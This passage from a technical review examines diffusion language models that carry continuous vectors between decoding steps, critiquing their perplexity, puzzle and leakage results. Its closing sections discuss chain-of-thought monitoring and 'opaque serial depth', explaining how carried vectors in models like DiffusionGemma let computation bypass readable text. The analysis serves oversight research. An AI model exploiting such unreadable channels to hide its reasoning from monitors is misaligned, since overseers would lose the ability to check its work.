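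The encoder also adds information from its own, much larger training set. Zhou and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it complicates any comparison with a masked model that learned only from the training text.

### The expressivity theorem

Zhou and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 states that continuous diffusion is strictly more expressive than discrete diffusion. Fix a time $t$, and let $F_{\text{disc}}$ contain every distribution that a discrete model can produce at that time, with its tokens replaced by their vectors. Let $F_{\text{cont}}$ contain every distribution that a continuous model of the same architecture and size can produce. The theorem says

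$$F_{\text{disc}} \subsetneq F_{\text{cont}}.$$

There are only finitely many token sequences of a given length, so a discrete model puts all its probability on finitely many points. Gaussian noise gives every continuous distribution at $t > 0$ a density, so any finite set of points has zero probability. This proves that some continuous distributions are not discrete ones.

This proves that the two families differ, but not that one contains the other. If every member of $F_{\text{cont}}$ has a density, no member of $F_{\text{disc}}$ can belong to it, so the families don't overlap. The weaker claim that a continuous model can approximate any discrete distribution is easy to defend, because a powerful enough network could concentrate its probability tightly around the discrete points. But the proof never uses the architecture or the number of parameters, so it can't establish what a network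 of a given size can represent or learn. Zhou and colleagues write that "the actual gap may be small".

The gap also concerns the states between steps, not the finished text, which consists of tokens whichever model produced it. They extend the claim to final distributions, but with exact predictions, a masked model that fills one position at a time can produce any distribution over texts of a fixed length.

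A supporting lemma compares the information a sampled token can carry, at most $\log V$ for a vocabulary of size $V$, with the differential entropy of the network's raw scores. The $\log V$ bound restates the sampling wall. The comparison isn't valid, because differential entropy depends on the scale of the scores and can be negative.

Their other main result concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers $\Phi$ over and over without sampling tokens in between. Proposition 3.4 states that a continuous diffusion sampler can reproduce any such loop. The sampler takes $T$ steps of length $1/T$ in a direction $v$, so choosing $v(y) = T(\Phi(y) - y)$ gives

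$$y + \frac{1}{T}\cdot T\big(\Phi(y) - y\big) = \Phi(y).$$

The algebra is correct, but the proof picks the direction by hand. Denoising training pushes the network toward a direction determined by the data and the noise, which need not match the one in the proof. Zhou and colleagues also prove the converse, that a looped transformer given the step number can imitate a deterministic diffusion sampler as closely as desired, so neither is more expressive than the other.

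Continuous language models have usually done worse than discrete ones despite supposedly being more expressive, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training them. CCDD keeps the tokens to make training easier. It also receives a training signal at every noise level, whereas a looped transformer receives one only at the end of the loop.

### Perplexity and the problem of leaked answers

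Zhou and colleagues trained CCDD in three architectures. The "merged" version combines each token's embedding with its vector before the first layer, so it has the same number of main parameters as the masked baseline and needs almost the same compute. The other two keep tokens and vectors in separate streams. The "experts" version shares the attention weights between the streams and uses about four times the attention compute and twice the compute elsewhere. The "separate" version gives each stream its own weights. The table shows validation perplexity with Qwen's tokenizer.

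| Model | One Billion Word | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Masked baseline, 92.1 million parameters | 39.17 | 33.78 |
| CCDD, merged, 92.1 million | 29.22 | 29.18 |
| CCDD, experts, 104.0 million | 28.50 | 21.90 |
| CCDD, separate, 216.2 and 124.0 million | 25.76 | 26.59 |

CCDD lowered perplexity by 25% on One Billion Word and by 14% on OpenWebText at equal size. The paper's headline reduction of over 35% comes from the experts version, which uses considerably more compute per text.

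Perplexities under different tokenizers can't be compared, because tokenizers split the same text into different units, and a larger vocabulary gives the model more options for each. On OpenWebText, the masked baseline scored 33.78 with Qwen's tokenizer and 27.39 with GPT-2's, whose vocabulary is about a third as large. CCDD's 29.18 therefore can't be compared with scores that use GPT-2's tokenizer, such as the 21.90 that Jo and colleagues report for loopholing.

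More seriously, the vectors can reveal the missing tokens. The noisy vector at a masked position comes from an encoding of the token that was there, so a model that reads it has an unfair advantage over the baseline. When Zhou and colleagues left these vectors in, the merged model's perplexity on OpenWebText was 11.67. For the results in the table, they set the clean vectors at masked positions to zero before adding noise.

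This removes the direct leak, but some leakage may remain because the encoder still processed the complete text, so the vectors at visible positions can contain information about masked neighbors. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by encoding the partly masked text with RoBERTa, an older encoder that accepts masks. With RoBERTa and GPT-2's tokenizer, the experts version scored 24.56 against the baseline's 27.39, an improvement of 10%. The larger gain with Qwen may come from its better vectors, from leakage or from both.

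On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the experts version with RoBERTa averaged 39.57%, compared with 37.55% for the masked model and 42.35% for an autoregressive model of similar size.

### Few-step text and puzzles

Generation is a fairer test, since there is no clean text to leak. Zhou and colleagues generated 256 texts of 512 tokens and scored them with GPT-2 Large. CCDD with 8 steps had a better generative perplexity than the masked baseline with 256 steps. They call this a 16-fold speedup, although the ratio of steps is 32.

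The absolute scores are strangely high. With 512 steps, the baseline's average negative log-likelihood was 9.19, a generative perplexity of almost 10,000. CCDD with its best guidance weight scored 8.25, or about 3,800. Other researchers report perplexities of around 50 to 110 for ordinary masked models. The ranking may still hold, but Zhou and colleagues give no entropy or MAUVE scores to rule out repetitive text.

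The reasoning tests used models with 6 million parameters. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, here with nine variables. The Countdown puzzles use four numbers.

| Model | Steps or loops | Sudoku | 3-SAT | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion | 2 | 88.6% | 39.2% | not reported |
| Masked diffusion | 20 | 99.9% | 87.0% | 52.0% |
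| Looped transformer | 2 | 100.0% | 91.3% | 60.6% |
| Looped transformer | 3 | 100.0% | not reported | 68.2% |
| CCDD | 2 | 100.0% | 91.9% | 67.8% |
| CCDD | 3 | 100.0% | not reported | 73.7% |

CCDD and the looped transformer both need far fewer steps than masked diffusion. The Sudoku puzzles are too easy to separate the two models. They differ by only 0.6 points on 3-SAT, but CCDD leads by 5.5 to 7.2 points on Countdown. Any model that keeps a continuous state between passes thus seems able to get most of the improvement over masked diffusion.

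### Vectors that last only while a position is masked

*Sticky Jump Diffusions* (2026) distinguishes these hybrid methods by where they add continuous noise. CCDD adds it at every position, while two related methods, CADD and CANDI, add it only at masked positions.

*Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion model for Categorical Generative Modeling* (Zheng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents CADD, a method developed at Apple. CADD's vector at a masked position is the missing token's embedding plus Gaussian noise, and the network adds this vector to the mask's embedding. The vector starts to lose information when the token becomes masked. When the sampler fills the position during generation, the new token's plain embedding replaces the vector.

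If the position stays masked, CADD computes the next vector as

$$y_s = c_1\, \hat y_0 + c_2\, y_t + c_3\, \epsilon,$$

where the noise schedule fixes the three weights. The estimate $\hat y_0$ is normally the embedding of the model's most likely token. CADD is therefore close to soft-masking with $k = 1$, with two differences. The old vector retains some weight, so guesses accumulate over several steps, and the weight of the newest guess depends on the time instead of the model's confidence.

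CADD also has no separate output for the vector. Zheng and colleagues derive a squared-error term for it, but in most of their experiments they train only on token cross-entropy. The network receives a noisy version of the correct embedding during training, but during generation it receives a noisy version of its own prediction, which may be wrong.

On OpenWebText, their 168-million-parameter model had a generative perplexity of 44.6 with 1,024 steps and 35.3 with 4,096, while the ordinary masked model got slightly worse over the same range. Generation took no longer than with the ordinary model.

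Their larger experiment is the best evidence that a coupled method works at scale. They adapted Qwen2.5-Coder, an autoregressive model with about 7 billion parameters, into a diffusion model by training it on 65 billion tokens. The control, DiffuCoder, used ordinary masking with the same number of tokens and the same settings. Compared with DiffuCoder, CADD raised accuracy from 67.1% to 72.0% on HumanEval, from 74.2% to 75.7% on MBPP and from 12.8% to 17.6% on the hard part of BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark. The HumanEval gain is eight problems out of 164.

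*CANDI* (2025), by Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, explains why Gaussian noise alone works poorly for text. The noise blurs a vector and also hides which token it stands for, but these two effects progress at different rates, which *CANDI* calls a "temporal dissonance". Its method separates the two effects, so the model can learn how tokens depend on one another from the discrete corruption and how to denoise vectors from the continuous corruption.

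### Fewer vectors than tokens

A vector that describes the whole text doesn't need to belong to a position. In *Latent-Augmented Discrete Diffusion Models*, Shariatian, Simsekli and colleagues (2025) put the vectors in their own sequence, which can be much shorter than the text. Their framework, LADD, includes CCDD as the case with one vector per token and a frozen encoder. The model can denoise vectors and tokens together, or denoise the vectors first and hold them fixed while it denoises the tokens.

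An experiment on artificial sequences of 128 bits demonstrated the mechanism. A hidden number shifts a repeating pattern of probabilities, and once that number is known, all the bits are independent. A masked model has to infer the shift from the bits it has already filled, whereas LADD can determine it by denoising a single vector. When LADD finished the vector before starting on the tokens, it came close to the correct distribution after one or two token steps.

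On real text, Shariatian and colleagues found a tradeoff between how well the vectors predict tokens and how well the model can generate those vectors. The table compares models with 184 million parameters on One Billion Word. It gives generative perplexity at equal compute per text, with compute measured in billions of operations (GFLOPs).

| Model | Validation perplexity | Generative perplexity, 100 GFLOPs | Generative perplexity, 800 GFLOPs |
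|---|---|---|---|
| Masked baseline | 31.47 | 1,032.90 | 191.07 |
| LADD, 32 continuous vectors | 27.29 | 524.22 | 224.64 |
| LADD, 128 continuous vectors | 23.66 | 1,145.40 | 248.66 |
| LADD, 128 discrete codes | 12.28 | 1,095.01 | 220.81 |

The version with discrete codes cut validation perplexity by 61% but still generated worse text than the baseline at both budgets. This perplexity measures how well the model predicts tokens when it is given vectors made from the real text, and doesn't account for having to generate those vectors. The result makes CCDD's perplexity results less convincing, since the version with 128 continuous vectors is essentially the same design with the same encoder.

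Thirty-two vectors did better, but only at low compute budgets. On OpenWebText, 16 vectors for 512 tokens lowered generative perplexity from 298.40 to 138.74 at 1,600 GFLOPs. At 3,200 GFLOPs the difference was much smaller, 132.03 against 126.43, and at 12,800 the baseline was ahead, 82.38 against 97.88. Shariatian and colleagues linearly interpolated some values between the budgets they measured, so the size of the gap at 1,600 is uncertain. One would expect this crossover if the vectors mainly help the model coordinate tokens filled in the same step. With enough steps, the model fills in few tokens at a time but still spends compute on the vectors.

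### A vector that outlasts the tokens

In CCDD, CADD and LADD, a filled token is permanent. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, published in October 2026, reverse this arrangement. In their model, HC-DLM, only the continuous state persists, and the model chooses every token again at each step:

1. The denoiser reads the noisy vector and a noisy token sequence, and estimates the clean vector.
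2. The sampler moves the vector part of the way toward this estimate.
3. A small second network turns the estimate into a complete token sequence.
4. The sampler replaces some of these tokens with random ones and passes the result back to the denoiser.

The tokens act as a rough draft that guides the vector, and the model can revise any of them until the end. An encoder trained together with the model supplies the clean vectors. Ren and colleagues represent a whole puzzle solution with a single vector of 256 numbers, and text with 128 vectors, one per token.

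They also reran CCDD at the same size, replacing its frozen encoder vectors with their own learned vector. The table gives accuracy for models with 6 million parameters. The harder Sudoku puzzles need strategies that the training puzzles do not. The masked model fills the positions where its top guess leads the second by the widest margin.

| Task | Masked diffusion | CCDD, rerun | HC-DLM |
|---|---|---|---|
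| Sudoku, easier | 89.49% | 94.65% | 94.21% |
| Sudoku, harder | 49.88% | 70.73% | 72.41% |
| Countdown, four numbers | 50.8% | 81.18% | 84.41% |
| Countdown, five numbers | 21.3% | 25.35% | 37.52% |

In the rerun, a pretrained encoder can't explain CCDD's gains. But the comparison doesn't match training compute, because the coupled models are also trained with an encoder of about 8 million parameters, which is discarded before generation. HC-DLM's lead over CCDD is small except on the longest puzzles, where a wrong early token does the most harm.

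More vectors didn't always help. In shorter training runs, accuracy on the harder Sudoku puzzles rose from 55.81% with one vector to 71.11% with four, then fell to 45.52% with eight.

On One Billion Word, HC-DLM reached a generative perplexity of 75.5 with 128 steps, compared with 103.9 for a masked model, 77.3 for Plaid (an earlier continuous model), and 66.7 for an autoregressive model. Its entropy was 4.21, slightly below the 4.32 of human text. However, HC-DLM runs its denoiser twice per step to strengthen the influence of the token draft. With 64 steps, and so 128 denoiser runs, its perplexity was 80.1, slightly worse than Plaid's.

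The similarly named method in *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* instead denoises continuous representations of the tokens alongside representations of clusters of similar tokens.

### Vectors without tokens at 8 billion parameters

DSL-LLaDA, which Yu and colleagues built from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, keeps a noisy vector of 100 numbers at every position of its answer and chooses all the tokens at the end. Because it passes no tokens between steps, it is not a larger-scale example of coupled diffusion. It tests whether a large pretrained model can work from continuous states, but not whether vectors and tokens work well together.

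LLaDA takes token embeddings as input, so Yu and colleagues added a converter. It compares the noisy vector with a reference vector for every token in the vocabulary, turns the similarities into weights, and gives LLaDA the weighted average of its own embeddings. The result resembles a mask when the vector contains no signal and approaches a single token's embedding when the signal is strong. At each step, the sampler moves the noisy vector toward an average of the reference vectors for the 512 most likely tokens.

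This adaptation took only 1,000 training steps. Yu and colleagues measured repetition as the share of neighboring word pairs that are identical. DSL-LLaDA wrote more than 150 words, and its repetition stayed below 9% at every budget. Ordinary LLaDA avoided repetition at small budgets only by stopping early, usually before 60 words. Versions that forced longer answers exceeded 60% repetition with 16 or fewer network runs.

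With up to 16 runs, it also had the highest word overlap with reference summaries on all four summarization benchmarks. With 32 or more, LLaDA caught up on the benchmarks with long summaries. A control trained for as long with ordinary masks showed neither benefit. As with LADD, the continuous state helps most when the model has few steps.

The adapted model needs its new sampler. When Yu and colleagues ran it with ordinary unmasking and a small budget, repetition rose to 60–66%.

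### What passes to the next step

The methods differ in what their vectors represent and how long they keep them.

| Method | What the vector represents | How long it lasts | Separate loss for the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDD | A frozen encoder's representation of each position | From the first step to the last | Yes |
| CADD | The missing token's embedding | While the position is masked | Usually not |
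| LADD | An encoding of the text, often shorter than the text | Throughout, or fixed before the first token | Yes |
| HC-DLM | A learned encoding of the text or solution | Throughout, while tokens change | Yes |
| DSL-LLaDA | A token's reference vector | Throughout, with no tokens until the end | No |

Each step in CCDD passes on the tokens and masks along with 32 numbers per position, or 32,768 numbers for 1,024 positions, which is half the size of MetaState's memory. In training, noise limits how much information these numbers can carry. When signal and noise have equal variance, the 32 numbers at each position carry at most $32 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = 16$ bits about the clean vector, roughly enough to identify one token. This limit doesn't apply to a deterministic sampler during generation, because the sampler adds no fresh noise and each vector depends on the starting noise and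 all the predictions made since.

CCDD also trains the network to predict the encoder's vector for each position in the real text. The loss penalizes errors in this vector even when the token prediction is right. A loopholing hidden state has no such target. It is trained only through the tokens the network predicts from it, so two models could learn to store the same information in different ways.

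## Whether the carried information causes the gains

Models with a carried state write better text and solve more puzzles than ordinary masked models, but they also differ in other ways. A prediction made from a carried state uses more layers of computation. Most of these models also train differently, or for longer. CCDD learns from the vectors of an encoder that had already trained on far more text. Part of the improvement may exist only in the scores, because generative perplexity improves when a model chooses likely words.

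By the Markov argument, a hidden state computed from older tokens contains no evidence about the text beyond what the current tokens contain. It can only contain the results of earlier computation. The question is therefore whether a network does better by starting from those results than by using the same amount of computation on the current tokens alone.

### Perplexity measures a second pass

Both passes of two-pass training read the same masked text, so any perplexity gain measured this way must come from the extra computation or a change in training.

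This applies to both soft-masking and loopholing. Jo and colleagues don't say how many passes they use to calculate perplexity, but their comparison of training rates evaluates every loopholing model with self-conditioning always on, which means two passes. The ordinary model therefore runs 12 layers to predict each hidden token, while the loopholing or soft-masked model runs 24.

Longer training accounts for about half of the gain. When Jo and colleagues trained the ordinary model for two million updates instead of one million, its perplexity on OpenWebText fell from 23.05 to 22.54, which is 44% of the way to loopholing's 21.90. When Hersche and colleagues halved the training of the soft-masked model, its advantage over the ordinary model shrank from 1.74 to 0.85. Extra parameters account for less of the gain. Adding a small two-layer network at the input of the ordinary model improved its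 perplexity on One Billion Word from 27.60 to 27.21, compared with 25.95 for loopholing.

Loopholing also lowered an autoregressive model's perplexity, from 17.27 to 16.57. That 4% reduction is close to the masked model's 5%, but the autoregressive model's generated text hardly improved. A second pass can therefore improve perplexity by about as much even where there is little lost information to recover, which is another reason to doubt that the carried information causes the masked model's gains.

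The 12-point gain on the benchmark where the model supplies the last word of a passage has a similar weakness. Jo and colleagues give the model a mask for each token of the missing word, plus one for punctuation, and fill one token at a time. If the word is a single token, there are only two steps, so the state can pass between steps only once. Most of the gain probably comes from training or an extra pass rather than from a memory built over many steps.

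### Generated text and the length of the memory

Longer training explains almost none of the improvement in generated text, because doubling the ordinary model's updates barely changed its generative perplexity.

A deeper network closes more of the gap in generative perplexity between the small ordinary model and the small loopholing model. The 424-million-parameter ordinary model, which has 24 layers, closes about 39% of it. This is a loose control, because the larger model also has wider vectors and trained for a tenth as long. But the result suggests that doubling the depth of a single step isn't enough to match loopholing.

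Jo and colleagues tested whether two-pass training causes the gain by training a variant that samples a token from the prediction and passes on that token in place of the hidden state. After 200,000 updates, generative perplexity was 103.52 for the ordinary model, 93.71 for this variant and 55.04 for loopholing. Two-pass training with a sampled token produces about a fifth of loopholing's improvement.

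They conclude that information from before sampling is the main cause of the gain. However, a hidden state both preserves more detail than a sampled token and lets the next step continue a computation that sampling would have cut short. A randomly drawn token is also a weak baseline, because it is often a poor guess when the prediction is uncertain. Passing the most likely token would be a harder test, especially since soft-masking worked about as well on Dream-7B with one guess as with three.

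Jo and colleagues also varied how long the memory lasts. They generated text in 1,024 steps with a trained loopholing model and reset the state every $k$ steps. At each reset, the model ran a fresh first pass on the current tokens and used that result in place of the carried state. Generative perplexity improved as $k$ increased.

This is the best evidence that the state's history matters. The same trained network produced all the texts, so different training can't explain the trend. A single extra pass can't explain it either, because the model also receives one at every reset. But a larger $k$ also allows a longer chain of computation. With $k = 10$, the chain leading to a prediction just before the next reset is 11 passes long, or 132 layers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model benefits from remembering earlier steps or from computing for longer.

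### How the predictions change

Jo and colleagues also measured how quickly the predictions change and how certain they are. With $x_t^i$ for the predicted distribution at position $i$ and $T$ for the number of steps, the two measures are

$$D(t) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(x_{t+20/T}^i \,\|\, x_t^i\big), \qquad H(t) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H\big(x_t^i\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Time runs from 1 down to 0 during generation, so $D(t)$ compares each prediction with the one made 20 steps earlier.

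With loopholing, predictions changed faster in the first half of generation and more slowly in the second half than they did without it, and their entropy was lower throughout. Jo and colleagues interpret this as a phase of exploration followed by a more stable phase with less oscillation.

The faster early change is evidence against the idea that the state merely holds old guesses in place. But the curves measure how much the predictions change and how certain they are, not whether they are right. A method that made predictions overconfident would also lower the entropy. The curves also don't show whether the model makes progress during idle steps, because in 1,024-token texts about 20 new tokens appear over a typical 20-step interval, and these change the predictions too. Measuring $D$ only over steps in which no token changed would answer that question.

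### Feedback during part of decoding

Hersche and colleagues switched soft-masking on and off during generation with fine-tuned Dream-7B models. The table shows accuracy when the models used a quarter of the full number of steps and each blend included the top three guesses.

| Steps with soft-masking | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned control) | 19.0% | 27.0% | 59.5% | 17.3% | 30.7% |
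| Last 80% | 17.4% | 25.2% | 59.3% | 18.2% | 30.0% |
| First 20% | 24.8% | 30.6% | 59.8% | 18.2% | 33.4% |
| First 50% | 24.8% | 30.7% | 61.8% | 19.8% | 34.3% |
| All | 24.8% | 30.8% | 62.3% | 19.8% | 34.4% |

(The paper gives the control's average as 31.4%, but its four scores average 30.7%.)

Using soft-masking only in the first fifth of the steps preserved about 71% of the average gain, and using it only in the first half preserved nearly all of it. Leaving it out of the first fifth removed the gain entirely. Hersche and colleagues conclude that soft-masking helps most in the first fifth. This holds for the programming benchmarks, where using it only in those steps gave almost the full improvement. On GSM8K, doing so gave only 0.3 of the 2.8 points gained, so the mathematics problems seem to need soft-masking for longer.

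All the rows with soft-masking use the same trained models and the same number of steps, so the large difference between early and late feedback must come from the feedback itself. The models had also trained with plain masks in half of their examples, so starting without feedback matched part of their training. Early guesses should matter most if they help the model coordinate its answer while few tokens are fixed. But they could also help by giving the network a longer computation before its first important choices, and switching feedback off removes both benefits.

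### Separating the state from the fine-tuning

In larger models, the effect of new training data can easily be mistaken for that of a carried state. When Zhong and colleagues trained only the new attention layer of Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement, LLaDA's instruct model improved from 78.62% to 80.06% on GSM8K with 256-token answers. Training the adapters jointly with that layer raised accuracy to 83.47%.

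But the unmodified model had not trained on the same data, and fine-tuning without the carried state produced all but 0.23 points of the full gain, a difference of about three problems out of 1,319. Training only the new layer doesn't isolate the effect of the carried state either. That version used the same data for 20,000 updates, twice as many as joint training, so the new layer could have learned from the data's style of reasoning as well as from the state.

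The result for LLaDA's base model is stronger. Training only the new layer brought GSM8K accuracy to 70.13%, slightly below the fine-tuned control, but joint training beat the control by 7.9 points. This lead is much too large to be chance variation in the choice of problems. It could still come partly from the training procedure, which scores two consecutive passes in every update, or from the extra layer. Testing the trained model with $\alpha = 0$, which cuts off only the carried state, would show how much the model relies on that state.

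Xia and colleagues ran a similar test on MetaState, erasing the memory before every step. Dream kept most of its gain, whereas LLaDA did worse than it did without MetaState. Dream's improvement must therefore have come mainly from the added modules and their training. LLaDA had come to depend on the memory, but this doesn't prove that the memory caused its gain, since a network can learn to rely on an input it could have done without.

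*Latent Refinement Decoding* provides evidence that the carried information contributes to the gains. Its blends improved a frozen model, so training can't explain the improvement, and replacing them with random noise made the model worse. The content of the blends therefore matters, but the method also runs extra passes before it commits any tokens, and these may account for part of the improvement.

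### Removing parts of a coupled model

Ren and colleagues use evidence from Sudoku to argue that HC-DLM needs both its continuous vector and the draft tokens it feeds back to the denoiser.

| Model | Corruption of the tokens | Easier puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, no vector | Masks | 89.49% | 49.88% |
| Vector without token feedback | None | 50.46% | 24.74% |
| HC-DLM | Masks | 75.59% | 48.25% |
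| HC-DLM | Random tokens | 94.21% | 72.41% |

A model without token feedback, which denoises only the vector and decodes it at the end, does much worse than the full model, so the continuous state alone is not enough on this task.

The evidence for the vector is weaker, because the model without it uses masks while the full model uses random tokens. When both use masks, HC-DLM does worse than ordinary masked diffusion on both sets of puzzles. Ren and colleagues attribute this to masks removing most of the draft's content, while random tokens leave much of it visible and let every position change until the end. But these are advantages of the token path, and in Sudoku tests by Deschenaux and colleagues, random tokens nearly doubled accuracy without any carried state. Isolating the vector's effect would require comparing HC-DLM with a model that uses random tokens and no vector.

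Zhou and colleagues use a Qwen encoder in CCDD, so a gain in language modeling could come from the encoder's training data rather than from the coupling of vectors and tokens. The rerun by Ren and colleagues answers this objection only for puzzles. For text, a similar control would use an encoder of the same size trained only on OpenWebText.

Guidance makes CCDD's generation results harder to interpret too. This technique combines a prediction that uses the vectors with one that ignores them:

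$$\ell_w = w\,\ell(\text{tokens, vectors}) + (1-w)\,\ell(\text{tokens}),$$

where $\ell$ is the network's raw scores for each token. With the weights written this way, $w = 0$ ignores the vectors, $w = 1$ is the joint model, and a larger $w$ exaggerates the difference the vectors make. To isolate the effect of the vectors, one should compare $w = 0$ with $w = 1$ in the same network. A score at the best of several weights also includes the effect of exaggerating that difference, which can make the text more predictable.

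### Generative perplexity and variety

Choosing likely words more often lowers generative perplexity and usually entropy. Loopholing lowers both, so part of its 55% improvement at 1,024 steps may come from less varied text.

One way to check is to compare results that happen to have almost the same entropy. The table pairs such results from Jo and colleagues and from Hersche and colleagues, with both results in each pair taken from the same paper.

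| Model | Steps | Entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masks, first paper | 1,024 | 5.637 | 108.94 |
| Loopholing, first paper | 128 | 5.641 | 83.10 |
| Ordinary masks, second paper | 1,024 | 5.450 | 50.46 |
| Soft-masking at equal training compute, second paper | 256 | 5.448 | 31.97 |

Loopholing's improvement is 55% and soft-masking's is 51% at the full number of steps, but at matched entropy they fall to 24% and 37%. Because some improvement remains at matched entropy, and with far fewer steps, less varied text can't explain all of it. The comparison is less consistent in the uniform-noise model. Loopholing with 64 steps scored 56.27 at an entropy of 5.538, while the standard model with 2,048 steps scored 75.45 at 5.537 (lower scores are better). But loopholing with 32 steps scored 75.55 at 5.551, slightly worse than the standard model's 73.95 at 5.547 with 1,024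 steps.

Sentence entropy is also a crude check, because it depends only on how often each token appears within a text. Shuffling the tokens would leave it unchanged, and it can't detect phrases that recur across different texts. Jo and colleagues measured such overlap with Self-BLEU, which is higher when samples share more short word sequences. With loopholing, Self-BLEU at 1,024 steps rose from 0.213 to 0.230, still below the 0.250 of human text, so there is no sign that the model had begun to repeat itself.

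The ordinary masked models in these two papers have almost the same perplexity on held-out text, 23.05 and 23.21, yet one has more than twice the generative perplexity of the other. Human text scores about 14.9 in both papers, so the scoring isn't the cause. Loopholing, at 49.13, barely improves on the other paper's ordinary masked model.

Hersche and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because Jo and colleagues don't give their masked model the time $t$ as an input. A more likely cause is nucleus sampling. Hersche and colleagues sample only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, while Jo and colleagues sample from the whole distribution. This would also explain why Hersche and colleagues' ordinary model has lower entropy.

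The comparison of HC-DLM with other models on One Billion Word has similar problems. Ren and colleagues used a guidance weight of 2.75 and Qwen's tokenizer, while the baseline results come from another paper, and most of those models presumably use BERT's tokenizer, which converts text to lowercase. GPT-2 may assign the same sentence a different probability depending on its capitalization. Accuracy on puzzles and programming problems avoids these difficulties, because using common words doesn't make an answer correct.

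### Separating memory from computation

One could separate the two remaining explanations by giving a model as much computation as a carried state provides, but no memory of earlier steps. At step $n$, a carried state is the result of up to $n$ passes through the network. The control would start from an empty state at every step and run the network $n$ times on the current tokens, passing the hidden state only between those runs. It would have to be trained with varying numbers of passes, so that its training included long sequences of them.

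For $T$ steps, the control takes $T(T+1)/2$ passes. That is 2,080 passes for 64 steps, which is feasible for a small model, but 524,800 for 1,024 steps. If the control matched the carried-state model at the same entropy, the gains would come from longer computation, and carrying the state would be a way to get them with less compute. If the carried-state model still did better, its history would contribute something that repeated computation on the current tokens can't.

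Swapping states between runs would test this with less computation. One could take a text, reveal the same tokens in two orders and save the state from each run. Both runs end with the same visible tokens, so a perfect denoiser would predict the same thing from either state. If a real model's predictions changed after a swap, the state must contain something specific to its history. To find out whether that history helps, one could score the predictions against the hidden tokens after each swap and after a fresh start with equal computation.

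## Whether a carried distribution over tokens can be read

When a model passes vectors from step to step, the saved text does not fully record what each step received. In soft-masking and similar methods, each vector is an average of token embeddings, so a reader can try to list the tokens that went into it. The best evidence on whether this works comes from DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that carries such an average at every position.

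### Why monitors read written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check this text, often with a second model, for signs of misuse or cheating on a task. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) points out that such behavior is often visible only in the chain of thought, and that monitors do much better when they can read it. Some proposals for showing that a capable system is safe to deploy depend heavily on this monitoring.

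A model's written reasoning could still differ from its actual computation, but on hard problems the architecture gives a reason to expect them to match. In an ordinary transformer, a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model first writes it as a token. If a problem needs a longer chain of computation than the layers provide, the model must therefore write some of its reasoning as text. A carried vector adds a second route from the last layer back to the first, which doesn't require writing the result as text.

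The protection can weaken in practice. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but they think a deeper architecture may have contributed.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's computation into simple operations that each take at most two numbers. The depth is the length of the longest chain in which every operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to it, so a sum of four numbers has a depth of 2, because two additions run in parallel and a third adds their results. Opaque serial depth is the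 length of the longest such chain that never passes through a value people can read.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a simple nonlinear function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3:

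$$(1+1) + (1+2+1) + (1+2) = 9.$$

Suppose this network is a denoiser, and its output becomes its next input for $T$ steps. If people can read the number passed between steps, the opaque depth stays at 9 for any $T$, but if they can't, it is $9T$, which is 108 after 12 steps and 432 after 48. Sending a readable token alongside the unreadable number doesn't reduce this depth, because the longest chain can still run through the number.

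A diffusion model that passes only tokens between steps therefore has the opaque depth of a single step, if its partly filled text counts as readable. Opaque depth measures how much computation a model could do unseen, but it doesn't show that any model does this.

### How DiffusionGemma carries its guesses

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active per token. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model writes in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases. Each canvas starts as random tokens instead of masks.

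At every step, the model predicts a distribution for each position and the sampler draws a token from it. The sampler then accepts tokens in order of increasing entropy until the accepted positions use up an entropy budget of 0.1. All other positions receive new random tokens. The sampler chooses again at each step, so an accepted token can later be replaced by a random one. Generation stops when the top predictions no longer change and the average entropy is very low, which usually takes about 12 steps, or when it reaches the limit of 48 steps.

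The next step also receives

$$S = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell/\tau)\,E,$$

where $\ell$ holds the network's raw scores, $E$ is the embedding matrix and the temperature $\tau$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 48 steps. Each row of $S$ is an average of all 262,144 token embeddings, weighted by probability. A small feedforward network transforms the row, and the model adds the result to the embedding of whatever token is now at that position.

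DiffusionGemma thus closely resembles soft-masking with $k$ set to the whole vocabulary, but soft-masking blends guesses only into retained masks, while DiffusionGemma adds them everywhere, including at accepted tokens. The temperature also makes the carried distribution sharper than the prediction. If the model gives "tea" twice the probability of "coffee", the ratio in the carried average is about 5.7 to 1 at a temperature of 0.4.

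Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on opaque serial depth for both models.

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, carried vectors readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, carried vectors unreadable, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row is the worst case, since generation usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. The two DiffusionGemma figures fit a fixed depth of 11,136 plus 12,435 per step, which would put the usual ratio at about 8 to 10. The chain also can't continue from one canvas to the next, because a finished canvas enters the context as plain text and the carried vectors start again from zero.

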